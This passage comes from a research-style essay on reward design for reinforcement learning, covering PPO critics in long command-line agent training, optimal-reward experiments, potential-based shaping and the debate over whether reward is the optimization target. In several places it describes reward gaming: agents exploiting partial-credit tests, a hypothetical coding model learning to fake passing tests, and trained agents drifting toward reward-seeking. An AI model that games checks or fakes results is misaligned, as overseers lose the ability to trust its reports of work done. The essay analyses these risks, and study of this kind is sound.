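The coding runs show another weakness of explained variance. The categorical critic's score approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed. A failed policy's returns can be very easy to predict, so a high score does not necessarily mean that training is going well.

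### A better critic and a flat reward

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a better critic did not help. The team, mostly at Tencent, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on a Linux command line, sometimes over more than 300 turns. Each task has tests that check the result. In one run with an untrained critic, explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for about half of the recorded steps. When the critic had been trained beforehand, explained variance stayed positive and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. *EVPO* (2026) proves that a critic adds variance to the advantages when explained variance is negative and removes it when explained variance is positive.

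Yang and colleagues also tried different critic learning rates in preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. With a higher rate, explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the critic was no longer the main obstacle. If a hard task returns zero on almost every attempt, a critic can learn to predict zero, but that prediction gives the policy no information about how to make progress.

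This explanation is plausible, but the runs do not prove it. Explained variance had only just become positive, reaching 0.11 in one setting, so a much better critic might still have helped. A flat reward also does not reliably show that a model has stopped improving. In the main 122-billion-parameter run, the average reward stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the last 60 steps, while the score on a separate benchmark reached its two highest values, 61.8 and then 64.0 per cent.

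Yang and colleagues made the reward more informative. Instead of rewarding only complete solutions, they gave a reward equal to the number of passed tests divided by 20, so an agent that passes 7 of 10 tests receives 0.35 instead of 0. The reward still arrives once, at the end, so the critic still has to predict it from every prefix, but failed attempts can now receive different rewards.

They rewarded the number of tests passed rather than the fraction because harder tasks have more tests. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. The median task has four tests, so solving it completely earns only 0.2. Larger tasks therefore have more influence on the shared network, although the agent cannot favor them because it does not choose its tasks.

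Partial credit also carries the risk that an agent collects it without solving the whole task. In the preliminary runs, some agents kept extending their attempts to pass more tests. Yang and colleagues excluded tasks with tests that were too weak or easy to exploit, and they did not see attempts keep growing in the same way in the larger run. The final benchmark score counts only complete solutions.

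### Training without a critic

According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning and agent systems train without a value network. This avoids the problem of fitting values and saves memory, about 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments. But GRPO, which has no value network, needs several attempts at each task to form its baseline.

This drawback grows with the length of the task. Yang and colleagues point out that repeated attempts leave room for fewer different tasks in a batch, and that a group is complete only when its slowest attempt ends. In their trial, GRPO scored 51.7 per cent on the benchmark at both step 10 and step 20, while PPO scored 56.2 per cent at step 10, a difference of four tasks out of 89 early in training. VinePPO's method would not be easy to use here either, because restarting a command-line task halfway means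 restoring the state of the machine as well as the text.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, provide the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They used the same policy objective for both methods and varied the batch size. Their explanation is that a larger batch averages out noise but cannot correct a bias in the critic. For a batch of B attempts, the similarity between the estimated gradient's direction and the true one is roughly

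c / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 is perfect agreement, c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 128 attempts, PPO's similarity is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 8,192 attempts, GRPO leads by 0.90 to 0.78.

In mathematics, once batches reached about 1,000 answers, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic and caught up with versions that relied on it less. On command-line tasks, PPO still led at 512 attempts per batch, and the two tied at 2,048. Each command-line setting had only one training run. In the longest version of a simulated running task, two of the three PPO versions still led at a batch size of 65,536.

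Dropping the critic therefore removes the problem of fitting it but makes training depend on sampling enough attempts. This is worthwhile if attempts are short and take little compute, but not if each one takes an hour. T1 used batches of 512 long attempts, and Wei and colleagues also found that PPO performed better on command-line tasks at that batch size.

### When reward, data and algorithm change together

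The test-count reward seems to do better in Yang and colleagues' three main PPO runs, but the runs differed in more than the reward. Scores are percentages of benchmark tasks solved.

| Training tasks | Reward | Critic at the start | Score before training | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | Complete solutions only | Untrained | 43.8 | 47.2 |
| Synthetic, unfiltered | Tests passed | Trained | 49.4 | 59.9 |
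| Synthetic, filtered | Tests passed | Trained | 49.4 | 64.0 |

The first run gained 3.4 points and the third 14.6. The tasks, starting model, reward and critic preparation all changed between them, as did a technique that makes training use the same parts of the network that generated the text. Any of these could account for much of the difference. The runs show that the full recipe works, but not how much the reward contributed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the run with the complete-solution reward and everything else unchanged.

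The second and third runs are easier to compare because both use the test-count reward and the same starting model. At step 70 they scored 59.9 and 61.8, a gap of less than two tasks, so filtering may have mattered less than the final scores suggest.

The experiments on VAPO and EasyPPO avoid this problem by holding the reward and the data fixed while changing the learner. They are good evidence that the same reward can be easy for one learner to learn from and nearly useless for another. They do not compare two rewards, so they cannot show that a designer should change the reward instead of the critic. Comparing T1's two rewards would not settle that question cleanly either, because they rank partial solutions differently and so are not equivalent.

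Comparisons between reports are even less reliable, because "PPO" can refer to quite different learners. Yue and colleagues reported that VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME and PPO scored 5, but in Zhou and colleagues' comparison VAPO scored 54.9 and PPO scored 64.1. Zhou and colleagues' PPO trained the critic for 30 steps before the first policy update and used λ = 1, so it already had much of what had made VAPO better. They also used a newer model and tested VAPO without one of its seven changes.

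## Should rewards for aligned AI be chosen for the learner as well as for the intent?

A designer whose agent learns too slowly can change the reward or the learning algorithm. Some researchers see the reward as a training tool and would fit it to the learner. Others want the reward to state the intended goal, and would change the algorithm to speed up learning. A third option is to rank behaviours from better to worse, then choose the most learnable reward that agrees with the ranking. The choice matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because a reward that speeds up learning may also change what the system learns to do.

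### The optimal reward problem

The case for fitting the reward to the learner starts from the limits of practical learners. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the designer's goal from the agent's reward. They represent the goal by a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history in an environment. The agent never receives this score and learns only from its reward. The optimal reward for a given agent and range of environments is the reward r that maximises

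E[F(history of the agent when it learns from r)]

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) uses the title phrase to mean the search for such a reward. Because the agent is part of the definition, two agents that serve the same goal can have different optimal rewards.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards on a Q-learning agent in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Eating satisfies hunger for one step, but the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent per step. The obvious reward, which is positive for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Rewards that could take any two values for hungry and non-hungry steps did better. Because the task is not divided into episodes, adding a constant to the reward does not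 change the ranking of policies, so all these rewards rank policies identically as long as a step without hunger earns more. Singh and colleagues suggest that a reward with no negative values prevents the agent from benefiting from optimistic initial values, the same effect that made step penalties useful in Koenig and Simmons's analysis.

The best reward overall also depended on thirst. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty, but only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 helped. Some other rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent did not eat often enough.

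In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) report a larger effect. Their agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan far ahead. But it can detect the worm only by standing on it, and it does not remember which corridors it has checked. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

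Sorg and colleagues compared a reward of 1 per worm with a weighted sum of that reward and a bonus of

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. A search for the best weights gave 0.147 for the worm and 0.989 for the bonus.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, 1 per worm | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
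| Limited agent, best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent whose reward was exactly the designer's goal ate about 1/700 as many worms as one that moved at random. It probably found a worm in one corridor, learned to expect more there, and kept returning to the one place where a new worm could not appear. The bonus leads it to visit corridors it has neglected.

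The tuned reward is not equivalent to the designer's, since an agent with a perfect memory would probably eat fewer worms under it. Most of the reward comes from repeating actions the agent has not taken recently. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of such rewards disappears as the agent's limits are removed. In another version of the task, the agent could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Tuning the reward helped at intermediate depths but made no difference once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

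A reward that helps one learner can also harm a better one. Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward for Acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that must swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward was −1 per step. The best reward they found was the height of the tip minus 0.1, where height runs from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. This reward helped at every resolution of the Q-function except the coarsest. But it is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the agent did not discount later rewards, so an agent that could keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn the most by never finishing. It is unclear whether the arm's motor allows this, but the Q-learning agent did well because it did not find such a policy.

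### Rewards as reinforcement

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) also argues that designers should treat rewards as training tools. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the reward affects the network only through updates that make some actions more likely in some situations. On this view, a reward for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens whatever computations led the agent to pick up the rubbish, rather than giving the agent a measure of how valuable a clean room is. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking each reward will build into the agent.

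Even a correct reward can leave open what the agent learns to pursue. In one of Turner's examples, an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the training environment. Training then selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal.

If this view is right, two rewards with the same optimal policy can have quite different effects in training, so a designer has a reason to choose between them carefully. Errors in the reward may still do harm. In a reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world tends to get more reward by pursuing reward directly than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time unless reward and task agree perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want the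 task itself if reward and task agree in its early experience, and might later avoid exploring situations that would change what it wants.

Errors in the reward matter whether Christiano or Turner is right. In Christiano's account, each error gives reward-seeking an advantage over doing the task, while in Turner's it directly strengthens the wrong behaviour. They disagree about what an agent learns to pursue, and neither offers a way to predict this from the reward function alone. A designer who accepts Turner's argument therefore still has to check the trained agent's behaviour.

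A designer can also adapt the reward to the learner throughout training. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looks for rewards that leave the best policies unchanged, speed up learning and are simple enough for people to understand. One method designs the reward once. Another redesigns it as the learner's policy changes, so learners that start from different policies receive different rewards. Both assume a teacher who already knows the optimal policy and its value function, so neither can be used on problems that nobody has solved. A third method needs no teacher. The agent learns its own additional rewards, which are combined with exploration bonuses.

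### Keeping the help out of the reward

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook recommends that the reward express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A reward that does otherwise can teach the wrong behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded progress only to help the agent reach the goal, but the agent learned to ride in circles because it could collect that reward again on every lap.

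In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how often trained people make such mistakes. They recruited 30 people who had done research or taken an in-depth course in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a version of the food-and-water task with 200-step episodes. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97 per cent of the participants added other incentives.

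Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the plain reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent passed when food and water were as far apart as possible. So 53 per cent of participants had submitted rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

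One of these rewards gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water, hungry but not thirsty, earns about 0.5 per step. If it reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it can eat about ten times on average, and each meal earns about 0.5 more than a step of waiting, for a total gain of about 5. It then has to walk back thirsty, and each step of that walk earns 0.55 less than waiting.

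In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent loses about 1.7 in reward by walking to the food in the easy layout, where it is 3 steps away, and about 5 in the hard layout, where it is 9 steps away. On the longer route, the agent also has a 61 per cent chance of getting thirsty before it arrives. So the trip is worthwhile in the easy layout, but in the hard one the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. The participant who submitted this reward had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

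Most participants (83 per cent) chose the numbers by asking how good each state was. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, which is why a small reward for waiting can outweigh a large one for eating.

### Overfitting to a learner

Booth and colleagues also found that participants overfitted their rewards, choosing ones that suited the algorithm and settings they had tried but worked badly with others. To test this, they trained standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN, a variant of DQN, on every reward the participants had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's discarded reward kept a DDQN agent from hunger on about 138,000 of a million steps, compared with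 about 1,000 for the final choice.

The 68 per cent figure may be too high a measure of the problem, because a participant counted as overfitting if any discarded reward outperformed the final one with any of the three algorithms. In the DDQN example, the final reward was also about 100 times larger than the discarded one, so part of the drop may be due to scale, which the learner could correct by normalising rewards.

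In computer experiments, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25 was 0.11, which means that a reward that beat another at the first rate also beat it at the second only about 55 per cent of the time. The correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. In a separate test of 107 rewards that participants had tried, the correlation between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

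Factors other than learnability also affect these numbers. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and noise lowers rank correlations. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward. But the largest differences appeared again in 1,000 further runs. One reward gave 0.1 for a step with neither hunger nor thirst and −1 for every other step. Its average score was between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99.

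In these tests, the plain reward was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. Earlier examples also support changing the learner, since pretraining the critic greatly improved PPO's mathematics scores without any change to the reward.

But improving the learner is not always enough. If a language model never solves a task, the developer has to add information, perhaps through easier tasks, demonstrations or partial credit, and of these only partial credit changes the reward for the task.

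The boundary between reward and algorithm is also less clear than the textbook rule suggests. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to the reward in one of their algorithms. The bonus grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action, so it serves much the same purpose as the bonus for the worm-hunting agent. In tabular Q-learning, Wiewiora's equivalence lets a designer put the same advice in either the reward or the initial values. Wherever the designer puts the advice, correctness depends on whether it can change the best policy.

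### Correctness as a constraint

When a reward is changed, Bahrpeyma asks separately whether a solution to the new problem still solves the original one and whether the new problem is easier to solve. The first question has theoretical answers for several kinds of reward, but there is much less theory about the second. A designer can therefore treat correctness as a constraint and use experiments to find the most learnable reward that satisfies it.

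In the food-and-water task, the designer could keep the plain reward and add a potential of 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, a drink that ends thirst adds 0.495 to the reward, each following step without thirst subtracts 0.005, and becoming thirsty again subtracts 0.5. The agent gets immediate feedback for drinking but cannot gain extra reward by staying at the water. The ranking of policies stays the same in every layout, as long as the potential counts as zero when an episode ends.

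One participant in the study instead gave a reward of 0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to drink forever. The participants could not have entered the potential-based version, because its bonus depends on how the agent's state changes, and each of their four numbers applied to a single state.

This approach works if the designer knows the true reward and has a useful potential. The designer still needs an experiment to choose between potentials. In the lava task described earlier, the shortest-path potential helped but the straight-line one did not.

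Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that specifies the problem and one that is tuned to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then measure success by the first even if the second changes. Potential-based shaping is proven to leave the optimal policies unchanged, but after any other change the designer has to check that the training reward still leads to the intended behaviour.

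### When the true reward is unknown

Correctness can constrain the choice of reward only if there is a true reward to compare it with. Developers who train a reward model on human judgements have only an estimate of what people want. Bahrpeyma notes that if a learned reward replaces the task reward, invariance with respect to the original task is not defined unless an explicit construction relates the two. EPIC has the same limitation, since it needs both rewards to compare them.

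Applying potential-based shaping to a reward model preserves its mistakes. If the model scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one, so does every equivalent reward, and a more learnable version may only make the policy learn to give confident wrong answers sooner. Strict equivalence to the reward model may also be the wrong requirement. The policy gradient is nearly zero when all the outputs for a prompt earn almost the same reward, so an error that spreads out their scores could help a policy learn. Which errors help depends on the outputs the policy currently produces.

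A developer in this position should therefore put more effort into finding out where the reward model is wrong before making it easier to learn from. Slow learning leaves time to notice that the reward and human judgement are diverging, but this is a weak safeguard because it works only if somebody is checking.

### When training stops early

Few large training runs reach an optimal policy, so a training reward can still teach the wrong behaviour even if it ranks the best behaviour first. Suppose a developer wants a coding model to fix a bug or, failing that, to admit that it could not, and considers faking a passing test the worst outcome. The true reward is 1 for a fix, 0.5 for an admission and 0 for a fake, but the training reward is 1 for a fix, 0.2 for an admission and 0.6 for a fake. Both rewards are highest for a fix, but if the model cannot yet fix a bug, the training reward teaches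 it to fake the test.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy reward, one used in training in place of the true reward, unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. The coding reward fails this test, although it has the right optimum. The true reward with potential-based shaping added passes it, because shaping preserves the ranking of all policies.

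Even a reward that passes does not determine which policy the learner has reached when training stops. In the lava task, agents trained with either potential died more often early in training than those trained with the sparse reward. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a designer who trains a robot in a real building has to care about its behaviour during training as well as its final policy.

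### When the learner changes

A potential that helps at the start of training may be useless later, so a designer may want to update it. Suppose the potential changes from Φₖ to Φₖ₊₁ while the agent moves from s to s′. The bonus then has to be

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The agent arrives in s′ under the new potential and leaves under the same one on the next step, so the intermediate terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma warns that programs with a replay buffer can break this cancellation. If the program keeps the old Φₖ(s) but recomputes the other term with a potential from much later in training, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails.

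The program could instead recompute both terms with the current potential. At any moment, the agent would then learn from a reward equivalent to the original, but the critic's targets would change whenever the potential did.

Replacing the learner is a bigger change, and the low correlations in Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reward tuned for one learner may suit the next one poorly. If the designer tuned the reward by adding a potential, a poor fit can waste a training run and may prevent the new learner from succeeding, but it does not change which behaviour is best. A reward like the one for Acrobot can lead to the wrong behaviour once the learner is good enough to find that behaviour.

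### Auditing and reusing a reward fitted to a learner

An auditor who knows nothing about the learner can still check a reward that specifies the goal. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks for flaws in reward functions and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. They think their insights could also help people design cost functions and performance metrics.

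A reward that compensates for a learner's weaknesses is much harder to judge. An auditor who read the weights for the worm-hunting agent as a statement of the designer's goal would conclude that repeating a long-neglected action is almost seven times as valuable as eating a worm. To see why the weights make sense, the auditor has to know what the agent cannot see or remember, and then repeat the analysis for the next agent. Rewards that adapt during training add to the work because each learner may receive a long series of them. Devidze's requirement that rewards be interpretable makes each one easier to read but does not reduce their number.

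Potential-based shaping avoids most of this difficulty if the developer stores the task reward and the potential separately. The auditor can judge the task reward on its own and then check that the program computes the bonus correctly and sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If the developer provides only the combined reward, the auditor first has to work out which part is shaping.

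A reward tuned in one environment can sometimes be reused in another. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent whose model of the world was wrong in part of a small grid. In the dark grid, the agent could not tell two cells apart. In the windy grid, a fan blew it off course, which its model could not represent. The tuned rewards penalised going where the agent's predictions had been poor. In the windy grid, the reward tuned for the dark grid earned the agent 0.0782 worms per step, almost as many as the reward tuned for the windy grid itself (0.0806), while the designer's own reward earned only 0.0335. The reward worked in both grids because the agent was of the same kind and its model was wrong in part of each.

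Using a reward tuned for one learner to compare learners is riskier. Suppose a developer tunes a reward for an algorithm, removes one component of the algorithm and finds that performance drops. Booth and colleagues point out that the reward may no longer fit the changed algorithm, so the component may not be useful in general. Scoring both versions by the original goal does not solve this, because both still learned from a reward tuned for one of them. A fairer comparison would tune the reward separately for each version, with the same number of attempts.

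### Do equivalent rewards lead to the same behaviour outside training?

A trained agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on how its network generalises, and equivalent rewards can produce different networks. Wiewiora's result implies that two Q-learning tables with matching initial values favour the same actions, even in states that neither learner has visited. PPO has no such guarantee in ordinary training. Until its critic has learned to subtract the potential, the two equivalent rewards reinforce different actions, and these differences may last.

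Suppose the goal is the only red object in the training environment, and the designer adds a potential based on the distance to the goal. Every step towards the red object then earns an immediate bonus. This might make the agent more likely to follow the colour in a new environment, or the denser feedback might help it learn the layout and depend less on colour. The equivalence theorem gives no reason to expect either result. The designer could reduce the ambiguity between the goal and its colour by training in environments with other red objects, without changing the reward.

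The grid experiments show that equivalent rewards can lead to different final behaviour within training. Every agent learned the task under the sparse reward, but some agents with the shortest-path potential ended up looping. The layouts changed every episode but always came from the same task, so the experiments do not show how the successful agents would behave in an unfamiliar setting.

If an agent continues to learn after deployment, the kind of equivalence also matters. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies even if the environment changes, provided that the designer still handles the end of each episode correctly. A reward that only has the right optimum in the training environment does not guarantee this. The food-and-water reward that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty was correct when the food was three steps from the water. If someone moved the food to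 nine steps away and the agent kept learning from that reward, it would learn to stay hungry.
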